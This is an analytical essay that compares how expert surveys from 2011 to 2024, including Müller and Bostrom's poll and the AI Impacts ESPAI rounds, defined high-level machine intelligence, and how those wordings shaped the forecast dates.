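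It is unclear how many respondents noticed that manual work was now in scope. Müller and Bostrom first asked which research approaches would contribute most to HLMI, partly to make people think about what it would involve before they gave a date. Only 4.1 percent ticked robotics, while 47.9 percent ticked cognitive science. Respondents may have been picturing office work, or they may have expected robot bodies to be the easy part, and 35 percent did tick "embodied systems". Another result suggests that some people went through the form quickly. About thirty respondents ticked "no method will ever contribute to this aim", but only seven ticked "never" for the 50 percent year. More than twenty people must either have skipped the date or named a year by which HLMI had a 50 percent chance of existing, just after saying that no method would ever contribute to it.

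### The dates, group by group

The four groups had little in common beyond an interest in AI. The first had attended the 2011 conference on the philosophy and theory of AI, which Müller organized, and most of its members did no technical work. The second had attended two conferences on artificial general intelligence in Oxford in December 2012. The third was the Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence, which admits only published researchers. The fourth was made up of the hundred most-cited living authors in the field whom the organizers could reach.

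| Group | Invited | Responses | 10 percent | 50 percent | 90 percent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Philosophy and theory of AI | 88 | 43 | 2023 | 2048 | 2080 |
| Artificial general intelligence | 111 | 72 | 2022 | 2040 | 2065 |
| Greek association | about 250 | 26 | 2020 | 2050 | 2093 |
| Most-cited authors | 100 | 29 | 2024 | 2050 | 2070 |
| All | 549 | 170 | 2022 | 2040 | 2075 |

The combined 50 percent median of 2040 matches that of only one of the four groups, people from the conferences on artificial general intelligence, who made up a fifth of those invited but 42 percent of those who answered. The 50 percent medians of the other three groups lie between 2048 and 2050, so the median of those three combined would too. Müller and Bostrom allowed for this by giving "around 2040-2050" in their summary. The 170 responses may also come from fewer than 170 people, because the organizers counted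 a form twice if the respondent belonged to two groups.

A copying mistake has made the gap harder to see. AI Impacts' *Müller and Bostrom AI Progress Poll* and *Superintelligence Reading Group 2*, an online guide to Bostrom's book, both give 2022, 2040 and 2075 for the most-cited authors, but those are the combined figures. In the survey paper, the most-cited authors put the 50 percent year at 2050, not 2040.

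Because response rates were low, skeptics may have been less likely to reply. To check, Müller and Bostrom emailed 28 people who had not replied and pressed them to answer, and three did. Müller and Bostrom found no sign in those answers that non-respondents expected later dates, but rightly added that the sample was too small for a confident judgment.

### Most professions, or most workers?

Müller and Bostrom conceded afterward that they should have specified what they meant by "most", and noted that they had not said whether they meant most professions or the professions that most working people do. The example below shows how much these two readings can differ. Its ten job titles come from a slide that Nilsson used to present his employment test, but the numbers of workers and the two machines, a desk program and a service robot, are invented.

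| Profession | Workers | Desk program can do it | Service robot can do it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retail salesperson | 400 | No | Yes |
| Home health aide | 200 | No | No |
| Dishwasher | 150 | No | Yes |
| Security guard | 100 | No | Yes |
| Receptionist | 50 | Yes | No |
| Computer programmer | 45 | Yes | No |
| Paralegal | 25 | Yes | No |
| Financial examiner | 15 | Yes | No |
| Proofreader | 10 | Yes | No |
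| Geographer | 5 | Yes | No |
| **Total mastered** | **1,000 workers** | **6 professions, 150 workers** | **3 professions, 650 workers** |

The desk program has mastered most professions, but they employ only 15 percent of the workforce. The robot has mastered only three in ten professions, but they employ almost two thirds of workers. Only the desk program is an HLMI if "most" refers to the number of professions, and only the robot is one if it refers to the number of people working in them.

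The result of counting professions also depends on how someone drew up the list. If a statistician divides retail sales into six professions according to the kind of shop, the list grows to fifteen entries. The desk program still masters six, which is no longer most of them, while the robot now masters eight and passes, although neither machine has changed. Counting workers avoids this problem, but the number of workers in each profession changes with the economy, and would change a great deal if machines began to take the jobs.

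The result also depends on the threshold. If "most" means more than half, each machine passes on one way of counting, but if it means 80 percent, both fail either way. A higher threshold still leaves open whether to count professions or workers, as does any requirement short of "every." A machine that could do every job in the table except retail sales would cover nine of the ten professions but only 60 percent of the workers.

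Readers of an online interview series had run into the same difficulty. In XiXiDu's *Q&A with experts on risks from AI 2*, Nilsson proposed estimating when AI could do about 80 percent of human jobs. One commenter asked whether every job should count equally, even if only one person is paid to do it, such as flossing horses' teeth, or whether jobs should be weighted by the number of people who do them. Another pointed out that if holding a door open is a job, existing computers might already be near 80 percent.

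The words "one that" create another ambiguity, which Müller and Bostrom did not mention. Read literally, the definition requires a single machine that can do most professions. A thousand specialist programs that together did every job in the economy would not meet it, although they would affect employment at least as much. A respondent who expected specialist programs to arrive first and read the definition literally would give a later date than one who took it to be about machines in general.

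### A typical human in the operating theater

One expert wrote back that they could not say what a "typical human" is, though Müller and Bostrom eventually persuaded them to answer. Others may have had the same doubt and just picked a meaning. In comments on the form, far more respondents complained about how hard it is to write good questions than about how hard it is to predict.

Surgery shows why the expert had a point. A typical human cannot perform an operation, so a machine that only has to do as well as a randomly chosen adult would almost certainly pass. Most respondents presumably took "typical human" to mean a typical surgeon, which is the sensible reading but not the literal one. The phrase could also mean an ordinary person who has been through a surgeon's training. Medical schools select their students, so such a person would probably be worse than the typical surgeon. Suppose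 the typical surgeon completes 95 operations in 100 without serious error and the trained ordinary person completes 80. A machine that completes 85 would then match the trained ordinary person but not the typical surgeon.

For jobs that most adults can do, it matters little whether the comparison is with a random adult or with someone who does the job. A random adult with a week of practice would not differ much from a working dishwasher. The uncertainty is therefore greatest for skilled professions. The literal reading, which uses the random adult, oddly makes law, medicine and engineering trivially easy, so the real test becomes work such as cleaning and caring for the old, where Michie had already warned that every adult is an expert without knowing it.

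The next question on the form defined the human comparator more precisely. Müller and Bostrom asked respondents to suppose that HLMI existed and estimate how likely it was that, within two years and within thirty, there would be machine intelligence that "greatly surpasses the performance of every human in most professions". (The form used the phrase "any human".) "Every human" includes the best surgeon alive, so respondents did not have to decide who counts as typical. The question still covered "most professions", so superintelligence differed from HLMI only in its stricter comparator and larger margin. The median respondent gave a 10 percent chance of superintelligence within two years of HLMI and a 75 percent chance within thirty. For the thirty-year period, the median was 90 percent among the conference-goers interested in artificial general intelligence and 50 percent among the most-cited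 authors.

None of these doubts kept Toby Walsh from reusing the definition in his later survey of opinion about technological unemployment.

### What passed from one questionnaire to the next

Müller and Bostrom borrowed from the 2011 poll and acknowledged its influence. They listed it among the earlier surveys they wanted their answers to be comparable with, described its first question as "quite similar" to their own question about dates, and thanked Sandberg for helping to formulate their questionnaire.

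- **The condition about the future.** In 2011 respondents answered "assuming no global catastrophe halts progress". In 2012 they were to assume that science would continue without major negative disruption. The later version excludes more. A ten-year collapse in research funding is no global catastrophe, but it could well count as a major disruption, and a respondent who set it aside would give a slightly earlier date.
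- **The probabilities.** Both forms asked for the 10, 50 and 90 percent years, and the 2011 invitation to write "never" became a box to tick.
- **The outcome scale.** Respondents in both surveys divided 100 percent among five outcomes, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad", and both forms equated the worst with existential catastrophe. The labels match almost exactly.
- **The abbreviation.** HLMI survived, although the first word behind it changed from "human-level" to "high-level". The "newly coined term" was new only when written out in full.

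Müller and Bostrom replaced only the definition, which determines what the forecast dates refer to. Their paper quotes the 2011 question without the sentence that defined its subject. AI Impacts' *AI Timeline Surveys* (2015), a collection of the wordings used in such polls, also omits that sentence, so a reader who relies on it would think the 2011 respondents were given no definition.

The dates in the second survey were earlier at every probability level. The combined 10 percent median moved from 2028 to 2022, the 50 percent median from 2050 to 2040 and the 90 percent median from 2150 to 2075. The first two changes are small, and a different mix of people could easily have produced them. The change at 90 percent is harder to explain that way, since the 90 percent medians of all four groups, skeptics included, fall between 2065 and 2093. The organizers' treatment of "never" doesn't explain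 it either, since the 90 percent figures left out a similar share of respondents each time, five of 35 in the first survey and 28 of 170 in the second.

The change of wording is a plausible explanation. If a few abilities, such as scientific creativity, turn out to be very hard to build into a machine, they will delay a milestone that requires them by name but hardly affect one that requires only "most" professions. A cautious forecaster's 90 percent year mostly allows for such difficulties, so the effect of a weaker requirement should appear there. This remains a conjecture, because the 2011 survey had only thirty usable 90 percent answers and nobody put the two definitions to the same people.

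### The name comes back

Bostrom's 2014 book reportedly went back to calling the event "human-level machine intelligence". An NZ Herald article on the book printed the 2012 definition under that name, and AI Impacts, citing Bostrom, also reports that participants estimated when "human-level machine intelligence" would arrive. The questionnaire they filled in said "high-level". The definition was the same, so the change of name doesn't affect the estimated dates, but it brought back the general notion of a human level, which Müller and Bostrom had considered likely to put people off. A reader of the book could easily suppose that 170 experts had accepted that notion and estimated when that level would be reached.

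In a passage that *Superintelligence Reading Group 2* reproduces, Bostrom himself wrote that the medians "do not have enough probability mass on later arrival dates". He thought a 10 percent chance of still having no HLMI by 2075, or even by 2100, was too low.

The abbreviation HLMI has had two meanings ever since. *Forecasting AI Progress*, the report on the 2019 survey, uses it for both "human-level" and "high-level" machine intelligence and spells out the adjective whenever it compares the two.

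### Did the definition come from the employment test?

The 2012 definition resembles Nilsson's employment test, but neither Müller and Bostrom nor the 2011 report cites Nilsson or Simon. Müller and Bostrom do not mention an employment criterion when they explain their wording. Nilsson's idea could still have reached them in two ways.

One possible route from Nilsson's definition to Müller and Bostrom's is through a paper in their reference list, *Mapping the Landscape of Human-Level Artificial General Intelligence* (Adams, Arel and colleagues, 2012), which appeared in the spring before the questionnaire. Adams and colleagues wanted a practical goal for research on artificial general intelligence and took one from Nilsson's article, quoting his sentence about paid tasks in full. But Müller and Bostrom cite Adams and colleagues only as a source for the label "artificial general intelligence".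 They also compiled the reference list after the survey, so it cannot show what they had read before they drafted the definition.

The other route is the interview series that Alexander Kruel, writing online as XiXiDu, published between 2011 and 2013 (Gyrodiot 2020, *XiXiDu's AI Risk Interview Series*). His question about dates repeats the one on the 2011 Oxford form, including the condition about catastrophe and the three probabilities, and adds only "roughly" before "human-level machine intelligence". The match is too exact to be a coincidence, so at least this question comes from the Oxford poll.

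Nilsson disliked Kruel's question as worded. He replied that intelligence has many components and that machines were already ahead of humans in several, such as calculus, chess and *Jeopardy!*. He referred Kruel to his essay on the employment test and replaced the question with his own, about when AI would do "around 80% of these jobs as well or better than humans". He gave a 10 percent chance by 2030, 50 percent by 2050 and 90 percent by 2100.

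In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom introduced those dates as Nilsson's opinion about when HLMI would arrive. He was quoting from an interview in which Nilsson names the employment test and restates it as a share of jobs done at least as well as people do them, which closely resembles the 2012 definition. Nilsson recommends an article with October 7, 2011 in its web address, so the interview took place after that date, but it may have come before or after September 2012, the date Müller and Bostrom put on their form.

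Müller and Bostrom's definition resembles Nilsson's, and they may have known his, but nothing documents that they derived theirs from it. The wordings also differ in ways that a straightforward borrowing would not explain. As MIRI quotes it, Nilsson's test concerns the potential to automate economically important jobs completely, and it does not compare the machine with a typical human. Müller and Bostrom did not require complete automation or restrict themselves to important jobs. Their comparison with a typical human, which caused most of the trouble over skilled work, appears to be their own.

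Kruel, meanwhile, revised his question after a reader objected that the term "human-level intelligence" confused the researchers he was interviewing. The reader suggested defining it as being about as good as humans or better, "perhaps unevenly", at activities such as programming, engineering and research. Kruel's later version kept "perhaps unevenly" and named science, mathematics, engineering and programming. His criterion was now a list of tasks, almost all of them technical work that AI researchers do themselves. AI Impacts counts 37 respondents across the series, with medians of 2025, 2035 and 2070, and observes that a machine might reach this milestone before it was fully human-level.

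## The 2016 survey: every task, better and more cheaply

The next revision of the question came in May and June 2016, when Katja Grace and John Salvatier of AI Impacts, working with Allan Dafoe, Baobao Zhang and Owain Evans, ran the first Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI). They kept Müller and Bostrom's way of asking for dates, which dated from 2011, but replaced the definition, as Müller and Bostrom had done before them. HLMI still stood for "high-level machine intelligence", but it now had to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers.

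The organizers invited everyone who had published in 2015 at NIPS or ICML, two leading conferences on machine learning, the branch of AI in which programs learn from data. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* reports that 352 of the 1,634 researchers contacted responded, or 21 percent. The organizers offered a payment, kept the survey to about twelve minutes and left its subject out of the invitation, so that people with strong views would not be more likely to answer. On average, the researchers who did not respond had more citations and about two and a half more years in the field. This probably had little effect on the predicted dates, since neither citations nor seniority predicted when a respondent expected HLMI.

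### What respondents read

AI Impacts' *2016 ESPAI questions printout* gives the three-sentence definition that respondents saw. HLMI exists when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Respondents should ignore "aspects of tasks for which being a human is intrinsically advantageous", such as being accepted as a jury member. The last sentence is "Think feasibility, not adoption."

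The organizers then repeated the Oxford condition that science continues without major negative disruption. They put a fixed-probability question about "HLMI existing" to half of the respondents and a fixed-years question to the other half, with spans of 10, 20 and 40 years. (They had meant to write 50, according to AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016).)

The paper on the survey gives a different definition from the survey itself. It includes only the first of the three sentences, which the abstract shortens to "outperforming humans in all tasks". Without the second sentence, machines would miss the milestone if courts did not accept them as jurors. The abstract also drops the cost condition, so a machine could reach the milestone even if it were very expensive to run.

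### Where the definition came from

In the supplement to *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, the organizers say they based their definition on Müller and Bostrom's. They wanted to capture the "widely-discussed notions" of human-level or general AI, and they call their version "more demanding" because machines have to be both better than humans at all tasks and more cost-effective. They add that earlier surveys with less demanding definitions should therefore give earlier dates, other things being equal. They published this prediction after seeing their results, so it is better treated as a proposed explanation than as a forecast that came true.

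On its results page, AI Impacts adds that the organizers changed the definition partly because they feared people had taken the old one to mean "a relatively low level of performance". The fear was reasonable, since a respondent could take "a typical human" to mean a random adult. But neither the paper nor the results page gives evidence that respondents in 2012 and 2013 read the definition that way.

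Other parts of the questionnaire also came from Müller and Bostrom's survey. The 2016 organizers kept the question about superintelligence within two years and thirty years of HLMI, but asked about machines "vastly better than humans at all professions". They changed "most" to "all" but kept "professions", although their new definition of HLMI was about tasks. In the paper, they describe this question as being about tasks too. They also kept the five-outcome scale for the effects of HLMI, but replaced "existential catastrophe" with "human extinction" at the bad end.

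The cost clause did not come from Oxford, and none of the earlier wordings that AI Impacts has collected mentions cost. The organizers do not explain in the paper why they added it. Fifteen months before the survey, however, Grace (2015), in *At-least-human-level-at-human-cost AI*, complained that people use "human-level" both for a machine that replicates human thinking at any cost and for one that does so at the price of a human. She thought the first could plausibly arrive years before the second and should be much less exciting economically, yet people often imagined that the two would coincide. The clause "more cheaply" picks out the second, so it very probably comes from this argument.

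### The changes, part by part

| Part | 2012 wording | 2016 wording | Effect of the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Human professions | Tasks of any kind | Unclear |
| Coverage | "Most" | "Every" | Much stricter |
| Comparator | "A typical human" | "Human workers" | Stricter for skilled work |
| Margin | "At least as well as" | "Better" | Slightly stricter |
| Cost clause | None | "More cheaply" | Stricter |
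| Help from people | Not mentioned | "Unaided" | Stricter, if at all |
| Exclusions | None | Advantages of being human | Easier |
| Feasibility clause | Implied by "can" | Stated | Little or none |

No earlier definition had anything like the row about help from people. Each of the other changes settled something the 2012 wording had left open, but most also raised a new difficulty.

The organizers no longer needed a list of professions once they defined the milestone in terms of tasks. But a task can be as small as filing a letter or as large as running a hospital for ten years, and a respondent who pictures short, separate tasks will expect the milestone sooner than one who pictures long ones. "Human workers" suggests paid work, so bringing up one's own children probably doesn't count, though the definition is unclear on this point.

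Physical work is the bigger problem. Sandberg and Bostrom's 2011 definition covered only "cognitive" tasks. The 2016 definition has no such limit, so read literally it also requires robots that can lay bricks and lift patients. But some respondents may not have thought of robots, since the milestone's name contains the word "intelligence" and the definition's only example is a juror. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, which reports a 2023 survey that reused the definition, raises this possibility. Based on testing of the questions, it suggests that people may include physical manipulation when they consider automating occupations but not when they consider automating tasks. If so, some of the 2016 dates refer to software alone and others to software and robots.

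The word "every" removes the question of whether to count professions or workers. It also makes the date depend on the single hardest task, whereas under "most" it depends on tasks of middling difficulty. If there were only five tasks, and machines mastered them in 2025, 2030, 2035, 2040 and 2090, they would have mastered most tasks by 2035 but not every task until 2090.

A forecaster who is confident that machines will master each task by some year should be less confident that they will master all of them by then. If machines have a 99.9 percent chance of mastering each of 1,000 tasks, their chance of mastering all of them is only about 37 percent, assuming success on each task is independent of the others. One advance may solve many tasks at once, so the right figure is somewhere between 37 and 99.9 percent. Few respondents are likely to make this calculation in a twelve-minute survey.

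If "every task" is taken literally, a single exception means the milestone has not been reached. AI Impacts (2014), a page on the meaning of "human-level AI" that the group has revised since the survey, argues that requiring machines to replace people in every economically useful skill sets the bar too high. If machines cannot entirely replace waiters because a few customers prefer human ones, this "will not make a large difference to anything". The organizers' exclusion would probably cover the waiter, since the customers want a human as such. It would not cover a skill that is simply hard, such as restoring frescoes. A sensible respondent might overlook one fresco restorer, but would then be reading "every" as "virtually all", the coverage of the 2011 definition.

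A machine now has to beat the people who do the work rather than a random adult, but the organizers did not say which workers. Suppose the typical surgeon completes 95 of 100 operations without serious error and the best surgeon completes 99. A machine that completes 97 is better than most surgeons but not all of them, and "better than human workers" could mean either.

The organizers required the machines to be unaided but did not say whether workers could use tools. A bookkeeper with a spreadsheet is much faster than one without, and a bookkeeper with the best available AI may be better than that AI alone. If workers may use any tool on the market, the milestone arrives only when a person adds nothing to what the machine does.

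Replacing "at least as well as" with "better" makes little difference for most tasks, but it causes a problem where people already perform perfectly. Anyone can count ten coins without a mistake, so a machine can count them faster or more cheaply but can't get a better answer. Read strictly, "better" would make the milestone impossible to reach, so respondents must have treated faster as better or ignored such tasks.

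Machines could also displace workers in large numbers before HLMI arrives, even though the cost clause suggests that the organizers were thinking of the labor market. AI Impacts imagines machines that replace every hairdresser by giving slightly worse haircuts at a much lower price. These machines would not meet the definition, because their haircuts are not better.

Under the cost clause, a machine that reproduces human behavior for ten billion dollars a year (AI Impacts' example) would not count. But the organizers did not specify whose wages to use for the comparison. A robot that costs $10 an hour is cheaper than a worker who earns $25 and more expensive than one who earns $3, and both workers may do the same job in different countries. The machines can also change wages. If robots at $10 an hour push competing workers' wages from $25 down to $8, the robots are no longer cheaper, and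 a milestone that had been reached would no longer be met under the definition. The definition also doesn't specify whether the cost includes developing the machine or only running it.

"Unaided" means that a program does not count if a person has to check its work. The organizers presumably meant without help on the task itself, since people design, repair and power every machine. But repairing machines is also a task, so under "every task" machines would have to do that too. The plural "machines" makes clear that a single machine does not have to do everything, which the 2012 wording left in doubt.

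Respondents were told to ignore aspects of a task for which being human is an intrinsic advantage. This answers the common objection that a machine can never be a juror because the law requires a person, but the machine would still have to weigh evidence as well as jurors do. It is less clear how far the exclusion extends. A patient may be comforted by a nurse because she is human, and a congregation may want a human priest. If those preferences count as intrinsic advantages of being human, much of the work that depends on personal contact becomes easier to automate. If they are part of doing the job well, the same work may delay the milestone.

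Respondents were instructed to think about feasibility, so their forecasts should leave out delays caused by employers, unions and regulators. The instruction doesn't specify whether the machines must already have been built, though the question about "HLMI existing" suggests that they must. When the organizers asked other respondents about occupations, they wrote that machines "could be built". For the narrow tasks in the same survey, their rule was that one of the best-resourced labs could do the task within a year if it chose to, but they gave no such rule for HLMI.

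The feasibility criterion also conflicts with the cost criterion, because a machine's price depends on how many are made. A robot that costs $2 million as a prototype might cost $50,000 if a factory made 100,000 of them, but no factory will make that many of a machine nobody has adopted. Respondents therefore had to imagine adoption to judge the price, even though they had to ignore it when judging whether machines could do the work.

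Together, the changes make the definition more demanding, as the organizers claimed. If machines could do every task better than the people paid to do it, they could almost certainly do most professions as well as a typical human. The main exception arises if the 2012 definition is read literally, so that a single machine must do all of those professions.

### One system under both wordings

Suppose there are 1,000 occupations, each paying $30 an hour. A company builds a system that matches the median worker in 600 of them but costs $90 an hour.

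| Requirement | The system | 2012 wording | 2016 wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 600 of 1,000 occupations | Met, if "most" means more than half of professions | Not met |
| Quality | Equal to the median worker | Met | Not met |
| Cost | $90 an hour against $30 | No requirement | Not met |

Under the 2012 wording, a system that can do most human jobs counts as HLMI even if it costs three times the human wage. People could dispute what "most" means, but the price would not matter. Yet at that price hardly any employer would use the system, except perhaps for night shifts or dangerous work, and the labor market would change little.

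Under the 2016 wording the system fails on all three counts, and fixing one or two of them would not be enough. If its running cost halved every two years, it would become cheaper than the workers after a little more than three years. If it also became better than the workers in all 600 occupations, it would still fail because of the other 400, and it would fail even if it met the standard in 999 of the 1,000.

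This suggests that the cost clause delays the milestone less than "every" does. With the same halving time, a system that cost ten times the wage would become competitive in less than seven years, and one that cost a thousand times the wage would in about twenty. AI Impacts notes that few current applications cost more than ten times as much to run as a human, though it does not think anyone can say how long the first human-level system would take to fall in price. The delay from "every" has no comparable limit, since the last task might take a decade or a century.

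The 2012 verdict is more useful for some purposes. AI Impacts points out that the arrival of a human-level machine, whatever it costs, matters for how people will react to it and for whether such a machine might acquire resources illegally and cause destruction. The cost matters for whether it replaces workers and produces very fast economic growth. A government worried about the dangers of the $90 system would want to take an interest before the 2016 milestone was reached.

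### The dates

The organizers fitted a gamma curve to each respondent's three answers, averaged the curves from both question formats, and found a 10 percent chance of HLMI within 9 years and a 50 percent chance within 45. That puts the 50 percent year at 2061, but other 50 percent years from the same survey are also in circulation:

- The median answer to the fixed-probability question, the format that Müller and Bostrom used, was 40 years, or 2056.
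- AI Impacts and the paper both give that median as 2057. The extra year may come from counting from 2017, when Grace wrote it up in a blog post.
- The team that ran the 2019 survey reanalyzed the data for *Forecasting AI Progress* and got 2058. They took the median of the parameters that describe each person's curve instead of averaging the curves.

In the fixed-probability format, the median answers were 15 years for a 10 percent chance of HLMI and 100 years for a 90 percent chance. In the fixed-years format, the median respondent gave HLMI a 1 percent chance within 10 years, 10 percent within 20 and 30 percent within 40. The fixed-probability group therefore put the chance of HLMI within 40 years at 50 percent and the fixed-years group put it at 30 percent, although respondents were split at random and given the same definition. Because the question format caused this difference, only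 the fixed-probability median can be fairly compared with the earlier surveys.

In earlier surveys that asked for probabilities, the median year by which respondents gave human-level AI a 50 percent chance ranged from 2035 to 2050. Grace found the 2016 survey's later date surprising, given how much machine learning had progressed since the previous survey, but less surprising given the new definition.

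### How much of the delay comes from the wording?

The gap is smaller when similar groups are compared. Müller and Bostrom's combined median was 2040, but their two groups of established AI researchers, the Greek association and the most-cited authors, both had a median of 2050. The 2016 median is six or seven years later than that, rather than seventeen. AI Impacts similarly argues that several of the earlier surveys probably included too many people who were optimistic about human-level AI.

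Part of the remaining gap may come from the three years between the surveys. In 2013 the most-cited authors expected to wait 37 years, and in 2016 the respondents expected to wait 40. If experts tend to place human-level AI at a fixed distance from the present, a 2050 answer in 2013 would become 2053 by 2016 even if the wording stayed the same. Only three or four years of the gap could then be due to the definition.

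Differences in who answered could easily produce a gap of that size, or conceal a larger one. In 2016, the aggregate 50 percent date was 30 years away among respondents who had studied as undergraduates in Asia and 74 years away among those who had studied in North America. About 30 percent of the respondents had studied in Asia and 25 percent in North America. Müller and Bostrom describe their most-cited authors as strongly American. If Americans already gave later dates than others in 2013, an equally American sample in 2016 would have given a later date than 2056, and the effect of the new wording would look bigger. The most-cited group was also much smaller, with only 29 replies. At least 224 people gave dates for HLMI in 2016, judging by the group sizes in the journal version of *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*.

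Walsh's result fits the organizers' explanation least well. He kept the 2012 definition almost word for word and still got medians of 2061 from AI experts and 2065 from roboticists. The organizers cite these figures as support for their own 2057 and call his question "almost identical to ours". That is hard to reconcile with their supplement, where they describe the 2012 definition as less demanding and expect it to produce earlier dates.

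The 2019 survey offers another, weak check on whether the wording of the definition mattered. Its organizers gave new respondents a looser definition, with no cost clause and with room for exceptions. The 50 percent year was 2060, against 2058 for the 2016 data analyzed in the same way. They also asked people who had answered in 2016 about the old definition again. For the 49 whose answers they could match, the 50 percent year moved from 2062 to 2076. If researchers in general had become that much more cautious, the looser wording would have brought the date forward by about twelve years and hidden the change. But the shift among the 49 was not statistically significant, so it is equally possible that opinion had not changed and the wording made almost no difference.

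When the organizers asked a smaller group in 2016 about every occupation instead of every task, the dates were decades later. The wording clearly affected the answers, but perhaps strictness as such did not. Someone who pictures "AI as good as people" may give much the same date for "most" as for "every".

The organizers could have tested the effect of the stricter definition in 2016. They were already assigning respondents at random to different question formats, so they could have shown some the 2012 sentence and the rest the new one. Without that comparison, the stricter definition is a reasonable explanation for a delay of a few years, but the evidence does not show that it caused any of the delay.

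## Full automation of labor: the same milestone asked through occupations

The 2016 organizers compared their definition with another of their own, though not with the Oxford one. They asked most respondents about HLMI and gave a randomly chosen minority a series of questions about jobs, ending with a milestone called "full automation of labor". *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* describes this as a "logically similar" question that emphasizes the consequences for employment. But in 2016 respondents put full automation more than seventy years later than HLMI, and the gap has exceeded fifty years in each of the three rounds since.

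### From truck drivers to every occupation

Respondents in the occupations group first read what it means to automate a single job. In the 2023 wording, printed in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, a job counts as fully automatable once "unaided machines can accomplish it better and more cheaply than human workers". The organizers then repeat the two instructions from the HLMI definition, to ignore any intrinsic advantage of being human and to judge feasibility, not adoption. Respondents gave dates for six events:

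1. the automation of truck drivers;
2. the automation of surgeons;
3. the automation of retail salespeople;
4. the automation of AI researchers;
5. the automation of an existing occupation that they chose themselves, as one likely to be among the last;
6. full automation of labor.

The organizers define labor as fully automated "when all occupations are fully automatable", meaning that machines could be built for any occupation to "carry out the task better and more cheaply than human workers".

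The exclusion and the feasibility clause therefore apply to full automation too, because its definition uses the term "fully automatable" from the first definition. But respondents had read that first definition five questions earlier. The restatement repeats the feasibility point with the words "could be built" but omits the exclusion and the word "unaided". Someone who remembered only the last sentence might have thought that labor could never be fully automated as long as some congregations wanted a human priest. The 2016 paper and the glossary that AI Impacts published for the later rounds print only the last part of the definition.

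Full automation of labor is an employment criterion, like Nilsson's employment test, but it covers all occupations, while Nilsson's test required only most paid tasks. The organizers cite neither Nilsson nor Simon, so the resemblance to Nilsson's test doesn't show that they drew on it. They cite the economists Erik Brynjolfsson and Andrew McAfee on the automation of labor, but for evidence about trends, not for a definition.

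### Which milestone has to come first

An occupation can be seen as one large task or as a bundle of smaller ones. The organizers took the first view, at least in passing, when they called an occupation "the task." Either way, machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers can also do every occupation, so labor must be fully automatable by the time HLMI arrives.

HLMI is therefore at least as strict a milestone as full automation, so a consistent respondent will not give it an earlier 50 percent year. AI Impacts draws the same conclusion on its results page for 2016. A consistent respondent could give HLMI a later year, because machines could fill every existing job and still fail at a task that is nobody's job.

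The weakest point in this argument is the step from tasks to whole occupations. Suppose a hotel pays a caretaker $30 an hour for six ten-minute chores, or $5 each. Six machines do one chore each for $4, but moving them in and out and passing information between them costs another $10 in total. The machines are cheaper for each chore, but they cost $34 for the full hour, so the caretaker is still cheaper overall. Looking after the hotel for an hour is also a task, and the machines do not do it more cheaply, so HLMI has not arrived either. The argument fails only if a respondent takes "task" to mean a short, separate piece of work.

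The exclusion could also cause problems if respondents applied it unevenly. They may set aside a patient's wish for a human therapist when they consider separate tasks, such as listening and keeping notes, but see that wish as essential to the job when they consider therapy as an occupation. The wording doesn't justify this difference.

Full automation is slightly easier to reach in one respect, because it requires only that somebody could build the machines, not that they exist. If this difference has any effect, the date should be earlier.

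The remaining difference is in the instructions. The organizers told the HLMI group, but not the occupations group, to assume that science continues without major negative disruption. The order of the two dates follows from the definitions only if both groups make the same assumption.

### The answers of 2016

In the aggregate forecast, HLMI had a 50 percent chance of arriving within 45 years, and full automation had the same chance within 122 years. The two were much closer at the 10 percent level, at 9 and 20 years. AI Impacts also published the plain medians, shown here in years for the questions that fixed a probability and as probabilities for the questions that fixed a number of years.

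| Milestone | Years until 10% | Years until 50% | Years until 90% | Chance within 10 years | Chance within 20 years | Chance within 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truck driver | 5 | 10 | 20 | 50% | 75% | 95% |
| Retail salesperson | 5 | 13.5 | 20 | 30% | 60% | 91.5% |
| Surgeon | 10 | 30 | 50 | 5% | 20% | 50% |
| AI researcher | 25 | 50 | 100 | 0% | 1% | 10% |
| Full automation of labor | 50 | 90 | 200 | 0% | 0.01% | 3% |
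| One of the last occupations | 50 | 100 | 200 | 0% | 0% | 3.5% |
| HLMI | 15 | 40 | 100 | 1% | 10% | 30% (within 40 years) |

The median estimate of the time until a 50 percent chance was 40 years for machines doing every task (HLMI) and 90 years for machines doing every occupation (full automation). When respondents were instead asked for the probability within twenty years, the median answer was 10 percent for HLMI and 0.01 percent for full automation.

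The forecasts are out of order well before the last occupation is automated. Respondents gave a 50 percent chance that AI researchers would be automated within 50 years, ten years later than the date others gave for machines doing every task, including AI research. When the question specified a number of years, the chance given for automating this job within twenty years was a tenth of the chance given for HLMI. The word "all" cannot explain this, since the question was about a single job.

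The answers within the occupations group are not consistent either. The median for full automation is 90 years, less than the 100 years for one of the last occupations, even though full automation requires automating every occupation. In the 2016 paper, the organizers give 50, 100 and 200 years for full automation. AI Impacts gives the same numbers for one of the last occupations, so somebody may have copied the wrong row. The mistake, if it is one, makes little difference to the gap.

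The gap also appears in every region for which the organizers published figures for both milestones. Respondents who had been undergraduates in Asia gave an aggregate forecast of 30 years until HLMI and 104 until full automation. For those who had been undergraduates in North America, the figures were 74 and 169 years. The Asian group's aggregate forecast for automating the work of AI researchers was 109 years, about five years later than its forecast for automating all occupations.

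### Four rounds, from 2016 to 2024

Grace has led the survey four times, in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, according to AI Impacts' *FAQ*. The organizers collected answers for the last round in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026, according to the Hungarian business news site Portfolio and SMARTmania's Czech news article *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*. They wrote to 19,874 addresses of researchers who had published at six leading venues in 2023. They received 2,052 responses, a rate of about 10 percent, and kept 1,580 after removing people they had invited by mistake.

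The table below shows, for each round, the year by which the aggregate forecast gives each milestone a 50 percent chance. The last column divides the wait for full automation by the wait for HLMI, both counted from the survey year.

| Round | Respondents | HLMI | Full automation | Gap in years | Ratio of the waits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2136 or 2138 | 75 or 77 | 2.7 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 | 3.7 |
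| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 | 3.9 |
| 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 | 4.1 |

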